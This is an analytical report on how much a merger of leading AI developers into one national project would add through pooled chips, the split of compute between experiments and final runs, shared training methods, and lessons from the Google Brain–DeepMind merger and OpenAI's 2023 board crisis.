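Outsiders can only guess how much training compute went into the closed models of 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run. Epoch had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but this remains unconfirmed even after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The scores alone are weak evidence about compute. In September, Epoch AI gave Astra 166 points on its index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra set a record in math but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, Astra's lead over Sol equals three or four months of progress. The estimated five months of progress from merging the five developers would add about six points. That would be a clear lead over the current best model, although rivals could close it within half a year if they kept improving at the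 same pace.

The most suggestive case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Anthropic reported that the model scored above the straight line that its earlier models had followed on the company's own version of the index. Progress had become between 1.9 and 4.3 times faster, depending on which model one measures from. Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's chip supply that the run used about 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's. That would fit the view that larger runs had started to yield gains again. But Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to its researchers and kept the details secret. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old line.

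### When AI systems match the best people

Larger jumps might have different effects once AI systems can do AI research as well as the best human researchers. Greenblatt considers this situation in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he describes as more speculative than his usual writing. His analysis doesn't apply to GPT-4.5 or to a merger at the end of 2025.

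He suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute could then give a developer three times as many copies of its AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. A standard deviation measures how much people differ. In a profession of two million people, a person one standard deviation above average ranks around 300,000th, and a person four above ranks around 63rd. Developers could choose a different mix, such as more copies of a less capable AI.

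The 1.2 figure comes mainly from earlier models. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation over the previous one in competitive programming. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar gap between o1-preview and o1 is plausible. All of these results fall within the human range, and he warns that the gains could shrink quickly above it.

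If a merger gave a project 3.5 times the chips for both training and running its AI, the same rule would give it about 1.8 times as many copies as the leading developer. Each would be 13% faster and about 0.65 standard deviations more capable. Instead of doing a larger training run, the project could use the chips to run 3.5 times as many copies of the leading developer's existing AI.

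## How a developer divides its chips between experiments and final runs

In 2024 OpenAI spent about 7% of its computing budget on the final runs that produced its released models, roughly two-thirds on other research and development, and about a quarter on serving users. A pooled project would have to divide its chips among the same uses, and a larger final run is only one way it could use the additional chips.

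### OpenAI's budget in 2024

Epoch AI worked out the split from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to these reports, OpenAI's spending that year was $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. The reports also gave $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread that cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual spending in 2024. It isn't publicly known how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch added the two and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

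Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch thinks its run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give a cost of about $390 million. GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, the reasoning models and a few others bring the total to about $480 million.

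The other $4.5 billion of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic training text and models it never released. The figures include projections for the last quarter of 2024, so they aren't exact, but they are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion and its widely reported losses.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, one of which has a very uncertain cost. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what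 works elsewhere. Of the two, only MiniMax fits that expectation, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or wait for the next run. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of its R&D FLOP.

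The shares also change from year to year. Inference grew to about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. But at Anthropic, serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion, or about two-thirds, paid for training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of this went to final runs.

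### A tenfold run by one firm

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had enough chips for a run about ten times as large as Grok 4's. Suppose it had used all 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilization:

1.7 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP

At 40% utilization the run would reach 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP, nine to twelve times as much as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the usual cloud price for an H100, the run would cost about $8 billion, half of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

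OpenAI could do this without a merger, but only by shutting down ChatGPT and stopping all its experiments for more than three months. A more realistic run would use 0.6 million H100-equivalents and leave the rest for customers and experiments. It would reach about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, three to four times Grok 4's compute.

Turning customers away would be very expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. Closing its service for 100 days would have cost it about $12.6 billion in revenue and freed only about a quarter of its compute. Many customers would have moved to its rivals and might not have come back.

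Customers also help developers raise money. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh repeats a joke that the point of inference revenue is to persuade investors to pay for bigger models. He adds that a developer that used most of its compute for inference would in effect be declaring that AI progress had stalled. On this view, developers want enough customers to impress investors and as many chips as possible left for research.

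A developer can also get the larger run by waiting. OpenAI's chip stock has grown about fourfold a year. If it normally put a quarter of its chips into a final run, then after a year of growth that quarter would equal its entire current stock. It could then match a run that used every chip today, without losing its customers or its experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending has also been rising fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

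Developers can shift some chips toward training. Epoch AI expected this would let them keep growing their runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their chip stocks grew more slowly. But moving chips to a final run leaves fewer for experiments, which the final run depends on.

### What experiments are for

Before a final run, engineers choose the model's size and design, the mix of training text, and how quickly to adjust the parameters. They can't calculate the best choices in advance, so they train small models with different settings and compare them. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that companies put a lot of compute into finding out "which training recipes work best". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer needs to be sure its methods are right before it pays for a very large run.

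xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI had the chips but lacked improvements in methods that other laboratories had found.

Many useful experiments use very little compute. Researchers seem to have first found three of the most important advances in language models with runs of around 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can complete in a few hours. These were the transformer, the design behind all the leading models; mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token; and multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model answers users. Such big advances are probably easier to spot at small scale than the many minor ones that developers combine today. Some methods also help more as models grow, so small tests can miss them.

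Engineers therefore repeat the promising experiments at larger scales. These trial runs, which Epoch calls "derisking runs", let them plot how the error falls as compute rises and extend the curve to the planned size. They drop methods that do best at a small scale but fall behind as the model grows. If the final run's error is higher than the curve predicted, they know to look for a mistake. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict GPT-4's final error on a collection of computer code.

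Developers also need some large trials, because a model's error is easier to predict than its abilities and some faults appear only at large scale. If a project tested ten designs at 1% of the final run's size and three at 10%, the trials would use 40% as much compute as the final run. On the same chips, the trials for a 100-day run would take another 40 days.

### How much more compute speeds up research

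By one rough estimate, a developer that kept its researchers but lost four-fifths of its compute would improve its methods about half as fast. The estimate treats the speed of research as a product of two inputs, each raised to a power:

speed of research ∝ (researchers' work)^a × compute^b

If the exponent b is 0.5, a fivefold cut divides the speed by 5^0.5 ≈ 2.2. If it is 0.43, the speed falls by half. The same formula shows what extra compute would add, if it works for increases as well as cuts:

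| Compute available for research | Speed with b = 0.43 | Speed with b = 0.5 | Speed if AI does all the research (b ≈ 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 1.6x | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| 3.5 times as much | 1.7x | 1.9x | 2.7x |
| 4 times as much | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.9x |

So a pooled project with three to four times the leader's compute would improve its methods 1.6 to 2 times as fast. The last column covers the case where AI systems have replaced human researchers. More chips would then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, and a fivefold cut in chips would slow research about 3.5-fold.

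The evidence for these estimates is weak. Nobody has measured the exponent in a controlled way. The 0.5 is an assumption, and the 0.43 comes from survey answers collected for the AI 2027 scenario. The formula also holds the number of researchers fixed, but a merger would bring in the other firms' staff.

Anthropic's spending on R&D compute rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. Doubling the pace with five times the compute gives an exponent of 0.43. This is a crude estimate, but it matches the survey's.

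The match is probably partly luck. A dollar doesn't buy the same amount of compute every year, and Anthropic probably also made its training runs larger and hired more people. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, says that AI is speeding up its research, though it is hard to say how much. If these other changes account for much of the progress, the exponent for compute alone should be smaller. If new improvements are getting harder to find, it should be larger.

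### The split in the AI 2027 forecast

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 estimates how a leading company will divide its chips. Dean calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast". The split doesn't depend on the government gradually taking control of AI development, which the scenario also describes.

| Use of compute | OpenAI in 2024, by Epoch AI | Leading company in 2024, by AI 2027 | Leading company in late 2027, by AI 2027 |
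|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 7% (final runs only) | 40% | 20% |
| Experiments | part of the next row | 4% | 35% |
| Other R&D, such as synthetic data | 66% | 21% | 28% |
| Serving users | 26% | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | not counted | 2% | 4% |

Epoch and Dean give fairly close totals for R&D in 2024, at about 74% and 65%. Their figures for training runs differ much more, partly because Dean's 40% includes attempts at a next-generation model as well as the runs behind released ones.

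His 40% also looks too high by his own description. He says it is consistent with 100,000 H100s spending four months on pre-training and two and a half on reinforcement learning, but those jobs would use only about 22% of a year's chip time at a company averaging 250,000 H100s. His 4% for experiments looks too low if, as Epoch found, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to work other than final runs.

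How this split changes over time matters more for a pooled project. In Dean's forecast, the leading company has 60 times as many chips at the end of 2027 as it had in 2024. It uses about 30 times as many for training runs and about 500 times as many for experiments. He expects AI systems to do much of the research by then and to produce far more ideas than the company has chips to test. A project at that stage would have a strong reason to put most of its extra chips into experiments. That reason is weaker today because people still do much of the work.

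### One larger run or more research

At OpenAI's 2024 prices, making all its final runs 3.5 times as large would have cost an extra $1.2 billion, compared with an extra $11.3 billion for multiplying the rest of its R&D compute by 3.5. A project with 3.5 times the leader's chips could do both and keep the same split of compute between them.

The larger run would raise effective compute 3.5-fold once. Faster research would add less at first, but its gains would accumulate. If methods ordinarily improve threefold a year, a project whose research moves 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast would take 16 to 19 months to gain an extra factor of 3.5, and after that the gain from research would be larger. This assumes that the merged teams stop repeating one another's experiments.

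The project could also devote a larger share of its R&D compute to final runs. If it raised that share from 10% to 30%, the compute left for everything else would shrink by 22%, and under the formula research would slow by only 10 to 12%. On paper, a run three times as large would be well worth that slowdown. OpenAI didn't make this shift in 2024, and it chose a smaller run for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks it made the GPT-5 choice partly because competition left too little time for a larger run.

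A merged project would face less of that pressure, but a larger model would still cost more to run, and its methods would go out of date during training. If methods improve threefold a year, those available after 100 days would need about a quarter less compute. The formula may also undervalue experiments, since the larger final run might fail without trial runs.

Most experiments fit inside one site and use one kind of chip, so the project could start them soon after the merger. A joint pre-training run across several firms' sites might take nine to 18 months to prepare, and during that time the project should put most of its extra chips into research, including trial runs for the larger model. The right split after that is less certain. Once the trials show that the methods work at scale, the project could reasonably give final runs 20 to 30% of its R&D compute, two to three times OpenAI's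 share in 2024. Putting nearly every chip into a single run makes sense only if the government needs one model by a fixed date and can accept slower progress afterwards.

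## What sharing secret training methods would add

A training method that gets the same result with half the FLOP doubles a developer's effective compute, just as doubling its chips would. A merged project could combine the firms' secret methods as well as their chips, and the two gains would multiply. If pooled chips allowed a run 3.5 times as large and shared methods made it 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute would rise 5.25-fold.

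Better training methods aren't a perfect substitute for chips, because they do little to help a developer serve more users. But some of them, as Greenblatt pointed out, help more in larger runs, which would favor a merged project. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest error level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

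### How fast training methods improve

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, largely because researchers measure different things.

Controlled experiments give the lowest figures. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small runs and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and Fogelson's team extrapolated from its small experiments to the much larger runs of 2023 and estimated 2.1-fold a year. All three estimates leave out secret methods and recent advances in reinforcement learning.

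Estimates from released models are higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with training compute and got sixfold, but its estimates for different families of Meta's Llama models ranged from 1 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

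The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. That measures how little compute others need to catch up with the frontier, and catching up is easier than advancing it.

The last column of the table shows how much better a developer's methods would be than a rival's if the developer were four months ahead. If methods improve threefold a year, for example, the leader's would be 3^(4/12) = 1.44 times as good.

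| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small runs | 1.57x | 1.16x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1x | 1.28x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3x | 1.44x |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores and training compute | 6x | 1.82x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2.15x |
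| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60x | 3.9x |

Sharing secret training methods helps the firm that is behind. The leader gains only if a trailing firm has found something the leader hasn't, so a merged project's advantage over the best single developer depends on how much the firms' secrets overlap.

### DeepSeek's published methods

Outsiders can't compare the secret training methods of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published many of its own. Three of them show how such methods save compute and how quickly rivals adopt them.

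While a model writes an answer, it keeps a record of every earlier token for later tokens to refer to. This record can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, compresses the record. DeepSeek reported that it was 93% smaller than in its previous large model. The smaller record makes it cheaper to serve users and to generate answers for reinforcement learning, but it does little to reduce the FLOP used in pre-training.

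Sparse expert layers, or mixture of experts, reduce the computation needed for pre-training. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In January 2024, DeepSeek reported that an earlier model of this type matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation, a 2.5-fold saving, although the two models were also trained on different text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other researchers' results that the typical saving is about twofold.

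DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which can cut chip time by up to half without changing the FLOP count. Berg and Ho already assumed 8-bit training in their estimate of a national project, so adding this saving to their figure would count it twice.

Other developers already had two of these three methods. Google researchers had published work on large sparse expert models since 2017, and Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used the design. Inflection AI, a smaller American developer, said in 2023 that it had trained a model with 8-bit numbers. A developer can also know about a method for years before using it. Meta knew about expert layers but chose a simpler design for Llama 3 to keep training stable. It adopted expert layers with Llama 4 in April 2025, and said it had trained the largest Llama 4 model with 8-bit numbers.

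MLA was the newest of the three. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used it in its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. The open models that OpenAI released a month later used an older way of shrinking the record. OpenAI may use MLA or something better in its closed models, but it hasn't said.

All this suggests that developers' methods overlap a lot. DeepSeek had far less compute than the American leaders, and many of its methods were versions of ones they already had or could copy from its papers. But published methods are a biased sample. A merger would add methods that the firms have kept secret, and those may overlap less.

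### Two developers with five secrets each

Suppose two equally capable developers start from the same public methods. Each has added five private improvements, and each improvement cuts the FLOP needed for a given result by a factor of 1.2. That size is plausible because most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and Fogelson's team reviewed gave gains of less than 1.5-fold. If the gains multiply, each developer's methods are 1.2^5 = 2.49 times as efficient as the public ones.

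If the developers have no improvements in common, the merged project gets five new ones, which multiply its efficiency by 1.2^5 = 2.49. If they already share two of the five, the project gets only three new ones, which multiply its efficiency by 1.2^3 = 1.73.

Gains often don't multiply fully, because two improvements may fix the same inefficiency. Gundlach and Fogelson's team expected a 21.7-fold gain from multiplying the gains they had measured one at a time, but the combined improvements gave only 7.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, that is 67% of the expected gain. Patel and Han found that better data gave a 12-fold gain over six years and better model recipes 3.7-fold, which would multiply to 44-fold. Their joint figure of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over the same period, or 71% of the expected gain on the same scale.

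The last column of the table assumes that all the improvements combine at 67%.

| Improvements both already have | New to each developer | Gain if they multiply fully | Gain at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 5 | 2.49x | 1.84x |
| 1 of 5 | 4 | 2.07x | 1.63x |
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 1.73x | 1.44x |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 1.44x | 1.28x |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 1.20x | 1.13x |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.00x | 1.00x |

The gain could also be zero if each developer has found a different fix for the same problems and the project can use only one of them.

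### How much the secrets overlap

The leading developers' models are close in capability. Ho and Denain's team found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, a spread of a little over four months. The two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* equals less than two months of progress.

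Similar scores are weaker evidence of overlap than they seem. They show that neither firm is far ahead overall, but the firms may have reached them by different methods. The two developers in the example would be equally capable whether they had all five improvements in common or none.

How fast rivals copy one another is better evidence. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran old and new models on the same tests in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the leading closed models of late 2025. According to Epoch AI, open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

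Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how secret methods spread. Researchers gossip, change employers and rebuild a rival's advance from the little the rival has published. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Firms also benefit from knowing that something is possible, because they can then direct their effort towards it.

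Open models may also be catching up because their developers can train on text generated by closed models, which is known as distillation. Epoch AI thinks distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, and roughly 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Distillation doesn't require knowing how a rival trained its model, so the four-month lag probably makes the firms' methods look more similar than they are.

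Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some private tests may have run the open models on services that degraded their performance. The newsletter Interconnects also doubts that a popular public index represents the true frontier. Cloutier and Kan's team ranks the open model Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in its own tests but still prefers Fable for daily work.

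Some leading firms seem to use much more compute than others to reach similar performance. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch isn't sure that this reflects better methods. If it does, merging the two firms would have made xAI's chips up to five times as productive, but OpenAI would have gained much less from xAI's methods.

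The firms also have different strengths. Ho and Denain's team found that Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. These differences, like Astra's lead in math and Fable 5.1's in software engineering, probably come largely from the data and practice tasks each firm chose.

The firms' secrets may therefore overlap least in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and Patel and Han's experiments support this for small models. Developers can all use much the same public web pages, but OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A project with both firms' tasks might train a model that is as good at math as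 Astra and as good at programming as Fable. A single efficiency figure would not capture that improvement.

### A rough estimate for all five developers

The speed at which firms copy each other's methods allows a rough estimate of what merging all five would add. Suppose each firm contributes a fifth of the industry's progress, no two firms discover the same thing, and every method reaches the other firms after six months. The leader would then gain only the other four firms' discoveries from the last six months, because it would already have the older ones. On a logarithmic scale, that is four-fifths of half a year's progress, or about five months' worth.

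If methods improve threefold a year, the leader would gain 3^(0.5 × 0.8) = 1.55-fold. If they improve tenfold a year, it would gain 2.5-fold. Both figures would be lower if labs have made the same discoveries or if their improvements don't combine well, and higher if methods leak more slowly. A gain of 1.2- to 2-fold seems most likely, though this is a judgment based on thin evidence.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the gain from sharing secret training methods equals one to three months of progress, compared with a little over five months from pooling the chips.

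### What would limit the gain

Before combining the firms' methods, the project's engineers would have to find out which ones work together, through the same kind of trial runs that precede any large run.

Some secrets would also be easier to share than others. Engineers can copy a text collection or a set of practice tasks from one firm to another, and they can reimplement a new model design in a few weeks or months. But much of the valuable work on training is code that keeps a particular kind of chip busy and stops huge runs from failing, and this code is harder to reuse on other chips. Sharing methods would therefore help soonest among OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which mostly use Nvidia's chips.

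The gain also comes only once. A 1.5-fold improvement equals about four months of research if methods improve threefold a year, and about two months if they improve tenfold. Even without a merger, the firms would have learned many of one another's methods within about half a year, before the project was ready for a joint pre-training run. The project would benefit most if it used the shared methods right away, in smaller runs at a single site.

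After that, the project would have to make its own discoveries, perhaps with fewer competing teams. If its methods improved 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would lose a 1.5-fold head start in a little over two years.

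## Merging two rival laboratories: Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged its two AI research laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. This is the closest real test of pooling two frontier teams, but it was easier than a national merger would be. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so no company changed hands. Both teams worked on chips that Google owned, and the government played no part.

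### Why Google merged them

Before the merger, both laboratories were building large models on chips from the same company. Brain, based in California, had developed the transformer and trained a language model called PaLM. DeepMind, based in London, had trained Chinchilla, a language model, and Flamingo, which also handles images.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that he wrote a short memo calling this split stupid because it divided both the chips and the best people. A host relayed a former Google researcher's view that OpenAI had bet everything on one project while Google gave everyone a quota of compute, and Dean said he somewhat agreed.

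Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who became head of the merged unit, gave the same reason, saying in an interview that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

The official announcement, *Google DeepMind*, by Pichai and Hassabis, was vaguer about chips. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis told staff that they also needed to work faster and simplify decisions, according to Google DeepMind (2023). The obvious pressure was competition from OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT five months earlier and GPT-4 only a month earlier. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023)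 called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

With two teams, the pooling factor cannot exceed 2. Google has never published how it divided its chips between them, but if each had half, the merger doubled the compute one project could use. At fivefold growth a year, that doubling equals about five months of growth.

### The first Gemini models

Gemini was the family of models that the merged unit was to build. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, recalls in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that work on it began in early 2023. The project would therefore have started at about the same time as the merger or slightly before it.

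Google chose leaders from both laboratories. Hassabis ran the merged unit, while Dean became Google's chief scientist, reported directly to Pichai and took charge of the new models. Dean and DeepMind's Vinyals were the original technical leads. According to Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Hassabis handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began.

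The teams also had to agree on software. Victor reported in *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI* that the two had distinct cultures and code, and had to reconcile differences over everything from remote work to programming. DeepMind's researchers already used JAX, a programming library that Google had built, which gave the teams a good starting point. Google trained the first Gemini models with JAX and Pathways, its system for spreading one job over many chips. It trained the largest model, Gemini Ultra, on its own TPUs in several data centers.

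Google aimed for a launch in the fall of 2023. It released the smaller models on December 6, seven and a half months after the merger, and Ultra on February 8, 2024. The first release came sooner than the earlier guess of nine to 18 months for a joint run across several firms' sites, but the two labs had one owner, one family of chips and largely shared tools.

Dean said that having large teams in London and California, eight hours apart, is "never a recipe for easy collaboration", though he thought Google had handled it well. Others were less happy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, which summarized a June 2024 Bloomberg report and described a sense of fatigue that Gemini's early problems had made worse.

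Consolidation also took 18 months, longer than the announcement suggested, even though one company already owned everything involved. In April 2024 Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining model-building teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, to concentrate compute-heavy work in one place. The team behind the Gemini chatbot followed in October. Peers argued in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw* that the team's old place in the search and advertising division had held Google back against OpenAI.

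### Google's standing before and after

Google was behind when it merged the laboratories. PaLM 2, the model it released in May 2023, scored below OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

A year after the merger, Google had roughly caught up with GPT-4, though not with everything its rivals had released since. Gemini Ultra came out 11 months after GPT-4. Google reported that Ultra answered 90.0% of the MMLU questions correctly, against 86.4% for GPT-4, but it had used a more elaborate prompting method for Ultra. When both models got the same five worked examples, Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

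In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals and pushed OpenAI into declaring a "code red", according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* reported that the number of regular Gemini users had more than doubled in a year, to 900 million.

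By then Google's models were falling behind. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, missed that date and others, and eventually cancelled the model. In August the head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's strongest released model behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, put Gemini eighth or ninth and gave the very confident opinion that it had zero chance of returning to the frontier. Google announced Gemini 4 on September 30.

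Little of this can be credited to the merger. Pichai said it helped speed up Gemini, which is plausible because neither laboratory alone could have used as many chips. It may well have brought a competitive model forward by some months. But Google took 31 months to reach first place after the merger, and meanwhile it also bought far more chips, improved its methods and brought its co-founder Sergey Brin back to work on the models. Nobody knows how Brain or DeepMind would have done alone. The merged unit was first in November 2025 and well behind nine months later, so the merger can't explain both positions. Anthropic overtook Google without merging with anyone.

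Owning a lot of chips was not enough either. In 2023, while Google was still building Gemini, Sifted reported an estimate that Google would have 20 times as much computing power as OpenAI by the end of 2024. That estimate counted all of Google's infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's later figures, DeepMind itself had only slightly more chips than OpenAI at the end of 2024.

### What went wrong in 2026

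The merger was meant to end the fragmentation of chips and people, but some of it came back. Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too little capacity for areas that proved critical, such as coding. Four blamed Google's bureaucracy for slower releases than its rivals'. DeepMind also competed with Google Cloud for TPUs. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors.

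A state project would have similar disputes, probably among more parties. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the firms' paying customers would all want a share of the pooled chips.

Google also lost many of its best-known researchers. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chairman, and Dean and Vinyals left with two other senior engineers to found a startup.

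Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a lot of money, because they wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those firms went public, and because being behind was frustrating. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people burn out. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that poor morale was delaying models. Money may not explain Jumper's move. The journalist who covered it for Fortune (2026) had interviewed him many times and thought he would only have left for a better scientific opportunity.

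Some of this goes back to the merger. Staff in London saw the 2026 changes as a further loss of DeepMind's independence, though Google disputes that power is moving to California. But most of the motives for leaving would have existed without the merger, and researchers were leaving well before it. Most of the eight researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 had left Google by the end of 2022.

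### The threat to leave OpenAI

A government can take control of a company's chips, but it can't make the researchers stay. That mattered at OpenAI after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire him to lead a new research team. More than 500 OpenAI employees, and soon more than 700 of about 770, signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the board left.

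The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. It also had the chips and a license to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have rebuilt much of their work there.

Signing was easier than resigning, though. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and didn't want to work at Microsoft. Staff also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a sale of employee shares that OpenAI was arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion. The episode shows that nearly a whole laboratory can act together against an unwelcome change of control, but not how many employees would have left.

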